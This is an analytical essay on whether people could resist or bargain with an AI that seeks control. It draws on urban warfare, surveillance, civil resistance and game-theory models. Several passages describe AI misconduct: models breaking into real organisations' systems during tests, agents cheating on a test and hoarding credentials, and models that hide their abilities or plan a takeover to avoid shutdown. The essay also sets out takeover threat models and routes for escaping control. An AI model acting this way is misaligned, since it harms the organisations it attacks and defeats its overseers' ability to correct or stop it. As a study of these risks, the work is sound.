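Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured Mosul in June 2014 and had more than two years to prepare its defences. About 100,000 Iraqi soldiers, police, Kurdish troops and militiamen took part in the campaign to recapture the city, with support from American and other aircraft. They faced somewhere between 3,000 and 12,000 fighters.

The Iraqi government first asked Mosul's residents to stay at home, which limited its use of heavy weapons. Its best troops therefore fought from house to house, and the Pentagon later estimated the losses of Iraq's elite Counter Terrorism Service at 40 per cent. For the assault on the more crowded western half of the city, commanders closer to the fighting were allowed to call in air strikes, and the bombardment grew heavier. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers killed more than 100 civilians sheltering in the building. The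 Pentagon said that explosives stored there had made it collapse. The Associated Press estimated that 9,000 to 11,000 civilians died in the whole battle, some killed by bombardment and others by Islamic State.

| Battle | Government forces | Fighters | Length | Government dead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grozny, 1994–95 | 6,000 at first, later many more | 1,000–10,000 | 6 weeks | Perhaps 1,500–2,000 | Russia took the city |
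| Grozny, 1996 | About 12,000 | About 1,500 at first | About 2 weeks | About 500 | Russia withdrew |
| Grozny, 1999–2000 | Tens of thousands around the city | Several thousand | 6 weeks, after months of bombardment | Several hundred, officially | Russia took the ruins |
| Mosul, 2016–17 | About 100,000 in the whole campaign | 3,000–12,000 | 9 months | More than 1,000 | Iraq took the city |

The fighters held out for weeks or months, but they lost the city whenever the attacker kept going and was willing to destroy much of it. Most of the Islamic State fighters who stayed in western Mosul died there. The group later kept up a small insurgency, mainly in deserts, hills and villages.

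### Under the drones in Ukraine

Surveillance has improved much since Mosul. By 2025 cheap drones watched the front in Ukraine almost constantly, and anything that moved within at least 10 kilometres of it was in danger. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that year that drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

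AI has already improved such drones. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that automatic guidance in the last part of the flight raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The AI keeps the drone on its target, but a person has usually chosen that target. Choosing targets is fairly easy near the front because most civilians have left.

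Soldiers can still hide in cities, but only in very small groups. In the autumn of 2025, a few hundred Russian soldiers got into the city of Pokrovsk in groups of two or three, while many others died trying. Large formations could no longer gather near the front without the other side seeing them. Hiding kept some soldiers alive but made it much harder for them to act together.

Small teams can also stay hidden far from any front. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries parked near air bases deep inside Russia, including one base more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Preparations had taken about a year and a half, in a country with powerful security services. The team had the support of a government, an intelligence service and factories. A human resistance could not count on any of these after an AI takeover.

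### Choosing targets in Gaza

Gaza is a better test of whether fighters can hide among civilians. Before the war that began in October 2023, more than two million people lived there in 365 square kilometres. Israel controlled the population registry, could intercept many of the residents' calls and kept drones overhead.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It scored people by how closely their behaviour resembled that of known members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Israeli intelligence officers told him that a check of several hundred cases had found the system wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army replied that Lavender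 was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts examined each target independently. The army has not published an error rate.

Even with such tools, Israel did not find most of the fighters. In August 2025 *+972* and *The Guardian* reported on a classified Israeli database that named about 47,000 members of the two groups' armed wings. In May of that year, after 19 months of war, it listed about 8,900 of them, fewer than one in five, as dead or probably dead. The Israeli military disputed the journalists' figures, and some of the others may have been dead under the rubble. Israeli troops rescued only eight living hostages in two years, out of about 250 people whom Palestinian groups had seized. Most of the other survivors came home through negotiated deals. Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader whom Israel most wanted, stayed hidden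 for a year until a patrol came across him by chance.

By the ceasefire of October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths, most buildings in Gaza were damaged or destroyed, and Israeli troops held about half the territory. Hamas still had an organisation, and many of its fighters were alive and had stayed hidden, but they had not been able to protect the civilians around them.

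### The arithmetic of suspicion

A system that watches everyone will make many mistakes if the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose 5,000 fighters live in a city of a million, and the system recognises 90 per cent of them. It flags 4,500 fighters and misses 500. The number of civilians it also flags depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of civilians it mistakes for fighters.

| False-alarm rate | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
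|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,500 | 4% |
| 1% | 9,950 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 82% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 98% |

The 10 per cent error Abraham reported is the share of marked people who were not militants, whereas a false-alarm rate is the share of civilians who are wrongly marked. If one in ten of the 37,000 marked people was not a militant, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people, fewer than two in every thousand of Gaza's other inhabitants. Even such a low rate puts thousands of innocent people on a target list. When there are fewer fighters, false alarms make up a larger share of the people flagged. If only 50 fighters lived in the imaginary city, a system with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would flag about 1,000 civilians and 45 fighters.

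A government can crush opposition without knowing exactly who its enemies are if it is willing to lock up a large part of the population. In Xinjiang, in western China, the police combined cameras, checkpoints, phone inspections and personal records in a system that picked out people to investigate. Chinese documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists show that it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which they called training centres. Most had probably never planned any violence. The government says there have been no terrorist attacks in the region since the end of 2016.

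### Would an AI know who was who?

An AI would have several advantages over the armies Lyall and Wilson studied. They found that since 1945, states have done worse where people spoke more languages, but today's language models can already translate most widely spoken ones. Much of what soldiers of the 101st learned on foot, such as who owned a shop and whom he met, now leaves traces in phones, payments and camera footage. An AI workforce could read all these records continuously, which people would struggle to do. An AI would also never rotate home as soldiers do, so its promises to protect informers could be more believable.

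Machines might also be more careful than frightened soldiers. In *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?*, Van Wie and Walden (2023) propose that troops in armoured vehicles harm fewer civilians because their protection gives them time to check a target before they shoot. Their data from Iraq support this. An AI that could easily replace lost robots could let them wait even longer before shooting, if the AI cared about avoiding mistakes.

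However, information is useful only to someone who interprets it correctly. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack more than a year before October 2023, but officers dismissed it as beyond the group's abilities. A more capable AI might not make that mistake, but people who knew it was watching would give it less information. Lyall and Wilson wrote in 2009 that no technology could replace what patrols learned from talking to people. That claim now looks too strong for ordinary city life, where phones record so much, but it may still hold for a population that has stopped trusting its phones.

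An AI that ran short of data could recruit human informers, as Russia did in Chechnya, but they might mislead it. Members of several village forces that Peić studied used their position to settle private feuds. An AI workforce would also depend on people to maintain its cameras and networks, and some might quietly let the equipment fail.

How long people could stay hidden would depend on how much they tried to do. Suppose each member of a group has a 1 per cent chance every month of making a mistake that exposes everyone. One person alone would have an 89 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year, a group of five would have 55 per cent, a group of twenty 9 per cent, and a group of 100 almost none. Osama bin Laden avoided the world's most powerful intelligence services for nearly ten years after 2001, until they traced a courier to his house. Some people might therefore survive for years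 under an AI that watched most of the world, but an organised movement needs meetings, messages and supplies, and each can expose it.

To find rogue agents, people would have to pick out a few hostile programs among millions of legitimate ones, some running on the same computers. They could inspect those computers far more thoroughly than any army can search a city, but a rogue agent might look like an ordinary one until it acted.

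### An enemy that does not need to know

All of this assumes that the stronger side wants to tell fighters from civilians. Lyall and Wilson suggest that frustrated states often resort to mass killing to "solve" the problem of identifying fighters. Better weapons do not prevent this. *Military capacity and state perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* examined 60 governments and 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011 and found that stronger armies killed more civilians where the government faced few political consequences for it, as in autocracies. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* describes a similar pattern in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition targeted civilians less while the world was paying attention and more once United Nations monitoring had weakened.

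Russian drone crews have used surveillance without restraint in Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the front line. From 2024 they hunted people in the streets, including pedestrians, cyclists and ambulance crews, with cameras that clearly showed whom they were attacking. A United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that these attacks had killed almost 150 civilians in the city and nearby areas and were crimes against humanity. Many inhabitants fled.

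A self-sufficient superintelligence that wanted an area empty could target everyone there, so people would gain nothing by looking like civilians. They would have to avoid being detected at all, which is much harder in a city than blending into a crowd. An AI workforce would still need people to repair its power lines, so it could not target everyone without killing people it depended on.

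## Would the AI need people, and could people bargain?

An AI that needed people to repair its power lines would have to keep them alive, and they could refuse to do the work. Refusal has brought down human rulers. In March 1920, rebellious German troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Although no army had defeated him, he gave up after four days.

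### Withdrawing cooperation

Political scientists call this civil resistance, in which unarmed people use strikes, boycotts, protests and disobedience to force a change. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result.

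A larger dataset gives similar figures. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019.

| | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaigns | 51% | 16% | 33% |
| Violent campaigns | 26% | 12% | 61% |

Chenoweth thinks nonviolent campaigns do better because more kinds of people can join them, including people the government relies on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid. Stephan and Chenoweth found that when a government had responded with violence, large-scale defections by its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. However, they did not find that nonviolent methods made such defections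 significantly more likely.

The two-to-one advantage may be overstated. Campaigns that a government crushes at the start rarely enter the records, as Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined the data and found no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, though they also did not find that nonviolence backfires. For people facing an AI, how the nonviolent campaigns won matters more than which method wins more often. They usually won by depriving a ruler of workers, officials or soldiers.

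Nonviolent campaigns succeeded up to 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time between 2010 and 2019, by Chenoweth's count. The success rate of violent campaigns fell to 8 per cent. Movements that specifically demand democracy have failed about 90 per cent of the time since 2010, according to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, though the lab's *Countering Autocratization* lists South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh among the recent successes.

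Chenoweth puts more of the blame on changes in the movements than on stronger governments. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers now rely heavily on marches, which disrupt a government less than a general strike does, and on social media, which the police can read. More than half of recent nonviolent movements also had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Governments often send in agents to provoke that violence, and an AI that could impersonate thousands of activists at once might provoke it very effectively.

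### When the soldiers and workers are machines

A soldier may refuse to fire because his sister is in the crowd, but an AI's robots would have no relatives among the protesters. A human dictator's robots might still refuse to shoot if their developers had trained them to disobey such orders, but that would not help if the AI giving the orders also ran the robots. Stephan and Chenoweth note that resistance may have less influence over an opponent who differs from the protesters in language, religion or culture, and an AI would differ from them far more than any human ruler.

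Workers could still strike as long as machines couldn't do their jobs. In May 1974 Protestant workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government that shared power with Catholics. Power station workers cut the electricity supply, and the British army lacked the skills to run the stations without them. The government fell within two weeks. The strikers' control over electricity was decisive, though paramilitaries had also blocked roads and threatened people who tried to go to work.

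A strike is much weaker when the ruler has replacements. In September 1944 about 30,000 Dutch railway workers walked out to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run military trains and blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks. The famine that followed killed around 20,000 people. An AI that already ran food distribution could starve strikers in the same way, and every robot that could do a striker's job would make it easier for the AI to outlast the strike.

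### Why a deal can beat a war

Rulers often prefer to negotiate because a strike or a war would hurt them too. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the political scientist James Fearon's model to AI. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a way to divide it that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 and the winner of a war would take all of it. The AI would win with probability 0.8, but the war would do 0.1 of damage to each side. The AI can then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, and people can expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.7 and 0.9, and people the rest, is therefore better for both than war. That range is 0.2 wide, which equals the combined damage from the war. People would get less than 0.3 from such a deal, but still more than they could expect from fighting.

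The sides may miss this deal if they disagree about who would win. If people believe they have an even chance, they will expect 0.4 from fighting and refuse less. The AI still wants at least 0.7, so the two demands add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. In general, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds people's estimate of them by more than 0.2.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely between people and AI, because nobody has fought this kind of war before and test scores are a poor guide to who would win. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. Some people may be unable to imagine a machine disobeying, and so may be certain they would win.

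### A promise the AI could later break

A deal can fail even when both sides agree about the odds, if one of them is growing stronger. The table uses the same losses from war and varies only the AI's chance of winning.

| AI's chance of winning | People expect from fighting | AI expects from fighting | Most the AI would leave people in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
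| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.5 today and will be 0.95 in a few years. People who fight now can expect 0.4. If they wait, the AI will have no reason to leave them more than 0.15, and it may leave them nothing. The commitment problem is that the AI can promise an even split today but will do better by demanding new terms once it is stronger.

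Generous terms today may not make up for this. Suppose the two sides divide the stake once now and once after the AI has grown, and that a war now would settle both divisions. The AI could offer people the whole stake today, which is worth 1, but it could not credibly offer more than 0.15 of the later one. If people value the later division *F* times as much as the first, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.15*F* to them and war is worth 0.4 + 0.4*F*, so war is better for them when *F* is greater than 2.4. People who care about their grandchildren, or about the next thousand years, would put *F* far higher.

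Such a war would be a waste. If the AI could permanently bind itself to an even split, each side would get 0.5 instead of 0.4. But it is hard to find anything that would hold the AI to its word. The treaty the Sioux won in 1868 guaranteed them the Black Hills, but the United States took the land nine years later, after prospectors had found gold there. In 1980 the US Supreme Court agreed that the Sioux were owed compensation, by then more than $100 million, but they refused the money because they wanted the hills.

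Fast growth makes the problem worse. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 0.5 to 0.65, it could still leave people 0.45 afterwards, more than they would expect from fighting now. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can keep the peace when power shifts gradually, and he fears that AI will improve in sudden jumps. But even in a gradual shift, people might lose control in steps, each too small to be worth a war.

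Some disputes are hard to settle because the settlement would change the two sides' relative power. Goldstein's examples are whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep an off switch. If a compromise lets the AI improve itself a little, it will have slightly more power in the next negotiation.

For people, fighting early would probably mean shutting AI systems down while they still could. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) shows that people might do this even when both they and the AI would gain from continuing, if the AI could not make binding commitments. He also points out that any rule that shuts down AI systems once they become highly capable gives every capable system that wants to keep running a reason to hide its abilities. A system that hid them would therefore not necessarily be hostile.

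Goldstein's conclusion that war is fairly likely applies only to AI that has roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He leaves out much stronger systems because strategy matters little when one side can win with almost no losses, as when a person steps on an ant-hill. In the model, an AI that was certain to win and lost nothing by fighting would expect to get everything at stake (a value of 1) from war, so it would have no reason to offer people anything.

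### Would patience make an AI gentler?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) suggests that an AI might restrain itself even if people could not punish it. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they own. It can buy the zinc, take all of it, or take some each year and leave people enough to make further mining worthwhile. He argues that a ruler who expects to stay in power will tax people rather than rob them, because robbing them would leave less to take later.

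For example, suppose the AI could take 10 tonnes this year, after which discouraged miners would produce only 1 tonne a year for it to seize. Taxing the miners instead would yield 4 tonnes every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values a tonne next year at more than two-thirds of a tonne today. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could back itself up and would not die of old age.

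He thinks people would have other protections too. If there were several such AIs, people could move to the territory of one that took less. If an AI had only one chance to rob them, they could produce just enough for themselves until it paid in advance for more, because nobody can steal zinc that is still in the ground. He takes this last idea from a study of how communities in west central Africa dealt with bandits before colonial rule.

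This is an argument that people would survive, not that they would regain control. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, where an owner feeds, heals and educates enslaved people so that they produce more.

Patience has the opposite effect in Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026). The AI in his model earns a reward of 1 at every time step while it runs, and people have a fixed chance of switching it off at each step. It can accept that risk or take over, which carries a one-off penalty but makes it safe for ever. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, an AI that values each step at 99 per cent of the one before expects about 50 units of reward if it cooperates. Taking over would bring 99 minus the penalty, so the AI will try if the penalty is less than 48.75. A very impatient AI would not try to take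 over even if there were no penalty.

Saklakov then lets people respond. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting and both sides know it, people should shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has no reason to hold back, so there is no stable peace. People could reduce the AI's motive by making shutdown less likely. If they cut the chance to 0.1 per cent per step, the AI would take over only if it would lose less than about 8 by fighting. But people would give up their main protection to reassure an AI they did not trust.

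His result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a takeover always works. If a failed attempt meant being switched off, the AI in his example would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success, even if trying had no other downside. The second is that the AI would earn as much after a takeover as before. If it earned only half as much without people's willing help, taking over would be worth at most 49.5, slightly less than cooperating. An AI that could force people to keep working just as well would avoid that loss.

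Thompson's result also depends on how useful people are. Suppose the AI could rob the miners and then replace them with machines that brought it 6 tonnes a year instead of 1. It would get 10 tonnes at once and 6 every year after that, compared with 4 a year from taxing them. Robbing the miners would be better however patient the AI was.

### How much could people ask for?

Mohseni asks when trade with an AI that cared nothing for people would leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. In his model, the answer depends on the AI's independence, meaning the share of its full output that it could produce without people. If it could produce 60 per cent alone, their cooperation would be worth the other 40 per cent, so it would give them at most 40 per cent of all resources to keep them working. The AI's capability makes no direct difference, because greater capability increases its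 output with and without people in the same proportion.

People might not need a large share of resources. In the formula Mohseni uses, if AI made resources five times as productive in human hands, people would need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before. Trade could then work until the AI was 80 per cent independent of people. If resources became twenty times as productive, trade could work until the AI was 95 per cent independent. A fully independent AI that did not care about people would lose by leaving them anything, however little they needed.

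These are upper limits, and people could get much less. An AI with a strong bargaining position would give people only what it took to keep them working. Competition between AIs for human labour could raise people's share, but not above 40 per cent in the 60 per cent example. People could ask for somewhat more if they could also threaten to do damage. A threat to destroy a tenth of the AI's full output would raise the limit from 40 to 50 per cent. If the AI's output then grew tenfold and people could do no more damage than before, the threat would raise the limit by only one percentage point.

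People also gain little from being needed as a group if the AI can replace them with one another. If it can buy the same work from several groups, they will undercut each other until they gain nothing. The power workers of Northern Ireland had leverage because no one else could do their jobs. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its engineers might be able to demand a lot from an AI that still depended on them, but everyone else would have to hope that the engineers bargained on humanity's behalf.

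Mohseni and Thompson reach opposite conclusions partly because they set different standards. Thompson asks whether people would escape catastrophe, and a heavily taxed population would. But that population might still be worse off than if AI had never existed, so it could fail Mohseni's test. They also disagree about whether an advanced AI would continue to find people useful.

### Whether people stay worth employing

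Thompson explains in a footnote that a superintelligence might have people mine zinc, even if it could mine better itself, because its computers would have more valuable work to do. This is an example of comparative advantage. Similarly, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing one, because the secretary gives up less valuable work to type.

Comparative advantage shows that trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Suppose a miner produces zinc worth $20 a day to an AI, but the land and energy that support the miner could run a machine that produces $50 worth. The AI would gain $20 by trading with the miner and $50 by taking the land and energy. Unlike the surgeon, who can't turn her secretary's food into another surgeon, an AI might be able to turn a farm into more computing power. The economics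 writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni quotes as a defender of comparative advantage, makes an exception for this case.

Horses are a discouraging precedent. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. They could still have done some hauling, but once farmers had tractors, that work was worth less than the animals' feed and stabling.

A human body uses about 100 watts, less than many single AI chips. But crops turn at most about 1 per cent of sunlight into food, while solar panels turn about 20 per cent into electricity. Covered with solar panels, the field that feeds one person could therefore supply a machine with at least 2,000 watts. An AI short of robots might still gain by employing people, but one that could build robots cheaply would probably prefer to use the land for solar panels.

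Law could protect people by deterring the AI from taking their land. Mohseni replies that somebody would have to enforce the law against the AI. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on that AI's goodwill. Matthew Barnett suggests that an AI that no longer needed people would also have less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without using what they have. But it could leave them poor without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and energy.

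### Peace terms for each adversary

A lasting peace would need terms that still held after people had lost their bargaining power. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI systems improve, measuring their abilities better, and letting them own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose. He also suggests giving them their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. Human enemies have often limited their wars by stopping at a river or sparing each other's cities, but AIs might have no cities or civilians to spare, and their data centres might stand in human towns. A border would give both sides an obvious place to stop, but it would do little to restrain an AI that later became strong enough to ignore it.

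Mohseni argues that people should secure any binding commitments while they can still halt AI development, because an AI that became more powerful would dictate the terms. Like Cotra, he wants governments to track how much the AI still depends on humans for labour, chips and power.

Rogue agents would need almost everything from people, including computers, electricity and money. But most individuals would have no leverage over them, because if one owner refused to rent them a server, they could try another. Refusal would work only if nearly everyone joined in or a few large companies controlled the supply. Governments might offer to let agents that gave themselves up keep running under supervision, which could be easier than hunting for every copy. But the offer might encourage other agents to escape, and any that stayed hidden could use the time to grow. People would be the stronger side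 but might not remain so, and under the bargaining model that is when they have the most reason to act early.

People would have the most bargaining power against an AI workforce. Grid engineers, chip makers and miners could stop work together, and the AI could not quickly replace them. They would be unwise to return to work in exchange for money or comfort, because the AI could take those back once it had enough robots. They would do better to demand that humans keep control of the factories that make robots and chips, so that the AI would still need people. The AI would resist that demand more than any other, and it would have good reason to store spare parts and build robots before anyone thought of striking. People might regain control if they struck early enough, but the AI might no longer need their work if they waited.

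A self-sufficient superintelligence would not need human labour, so people could not bargain by withholding it. Thompson suggests that they could still pay such an AI to pollute less, if they could enforce the agreement. People would have to own something the AI wanted, and the AI would have to prefer buying it to taking it. Otherwise people would be safe only if the AI cared about them, or if they had constrained it before it stopped needing them.

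## Would people notice in time, act together and have help?

To constrain an AI while it still needed them, people would first have to notice that they were in a conflict. Most past resisters knew that they were. The Poles knew that Germany had invaded on 1 September 1939, and the Boers could see British troops burning their farms. Foreseeing an attack was harder. Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion of June 1941 but dismissed them, partly because he suspected Britain of trying to draw him into the war.

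Some peoples lost control to an enemy they had not recognised as one. The East India Company had traded in Bengal for about a century before it defeated the province's ruler at Plassey in 1757, with help from local bankers and nobles who wanted to replace him. It put its own candidate on the throne, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. An AI might be even harder to recognise as an enemy, because companies and governments would have chosen to give it much of their work.

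### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND has studied how American leaders might handle such confusion. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times over two months from the spring of 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the top US security officials meeting to advise the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

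The players first learned that a huge cyberattack had struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it. The agents had spread through computers around the world, had begun taking over factories, and did not communicate with anyone.

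What the players wanted to do depended on attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks worldwide as fast as possible | Vital partner |

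The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation. If American leaders blamed China for an AI's attack, they might start a war between the two countries best placed to stop the AI.

Attackers also plant false clues. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its makers had imitated North Korean code. Security researchers recognized the imitation within weeks, but the United States did not charge the Russian officers it held responsible until October 2020. An AI might plant more convincing clues. A government might also attack another country and blame an AI that had supposedly escaped.

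Many players thought that if the attacker was a rogue AI, an effective response might be nearly impossible, because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but did not know which those were or whether the government could organise a shutdown. They would have needed help from the machines' manufacturers, some of them abroad. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably got into the communication networks that any response would depend on. But officials could start at once on measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of power and water systems.

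The exercise shows what officials might want but lack in such a crisis. It can't show whether people would lose, because RAND's designers decided how far the agents would spread in a week and the players could not test whether any countermeasure worked. The designers also withheld the attacker's identity, which was bound to make attribution seem important. The more informative result is how differently the players wanted to treat China depending on who had attacked. In one of the runs, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Real officials could consult intelligence agencies and AI companies, which might help them do better, but they would also be under much more pressure.

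### Three emergency responses

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world.

| Measure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground | Widespread power and communication failures, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings shield the computers inside them, so many might survive |
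| Shutting down the internet | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and industry | Data can take too many other routes, and the AI would survive on the machines it already occupied |
| Specialised defensive AI that competes with the rogue AI for computing power or hunts it down and deletes it | A second AI that people might lose control of | It is speculative, and an AI that people can control may be too constrained to win |

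The first measure could easily hurt people more than the AI. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, it could survive while people lost the power grid and communications they needed to fight it.

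Shutting down the internet would be difficult too, because it has no central switch. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites, and companies run or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses would soon leave people unable to find websites, but an AI could use the addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

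Vermeer thinks defensive AI is the most likely of the three to work, but he concludes that none of them is reliable. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. These would do much less damage, and might be enough if people found rogue agents while the agents were still in a few known places. His pessimism therefore applies mainly to an AI that people discover late.

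### How long discovery took in 2026

There is now some evidence about how quickly people notice. Developers have disclosed that several of their AI models entered real organisations' computers during security tests in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the company's own case a "warning shot". Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that it had found an intrusion. A security alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the next day its staff realised that their own models were the intruders.

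One OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, when people had believed it was one or two. OpenAI could trace the attack because it had records of what its models had done. If agents were running on hijacked computers, investigators might find no such records.

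The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic found all three cases on 24 July, a day after it began looking. The two organisations it had reached had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth case, dating from January, in records that its first search had missed.

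Such delays would matter much more if the AI were copying itself. The table shows, for two rates of growth, how many copies of one program could exist before anyone discovered it.

| Time before discovery | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 8 | About 8,000 |
| 7 months | 128 | About 1 billion |

A real outbreak would run out of vulnerable computers long before it reached a billion copies, and none of the Claude models copied itself outside its test. But if agents could double in number every week, people who took three months to notice them would face far more copies than people who noticed within days.

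These cases could understate or overstate people's ability to detect a rogue AI. The Claude tests lacked real-time monitoring, which might have caught the problem sooner, and both companies have since strengthened their monitoring. But Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they were doing, and an AI planning a takeover presumably would try to.

### What the models were trying to do

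The incidents do not show that the models were seeking power. OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a difficult test by finding the answers elsewhere. Anthropic's models were doing exercises that asked them to break into a computer, and their instructions wrongly said they had no internet access. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the task.

Some of OpenAI's agents strayed further from their instructions when they stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This shows that AI agents can start accumulating resources together without anyone telling them to, though it falls far short of a plan to take over.

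In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had learned more and concluded that they had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It also said it should not have relied so much on what the models said they believed. Anthropic had full records and could examine the models' internal workings, but it still struggled to establish what they had believed. Officials facing an unknown AI would know far less. The RAND players wanted to understand the rogue AI's motives so that they could communicate with it, but they had almost no evidence of what they were.

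In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in September that a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and potentially more as AI became more powerful.

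Amodei is well placed to know what the newest models can do, but he offers no calculation to support his dates. Damage on the scale he describes would be less than 1 per cent of the world's yearly output. People could probably recover from that, so it would not by itself be a takeover. Recovery would be harder if the agents kept reinfecting computers that people had cleaned.

### Could governments act together?

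In all four runs of the exercise, the RAND players wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries later agreed, in September 2026, to hold talks on AI and open a similar channel for AI incidents, which some people compare to the Cold War hotline. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements of the channel from both governments.

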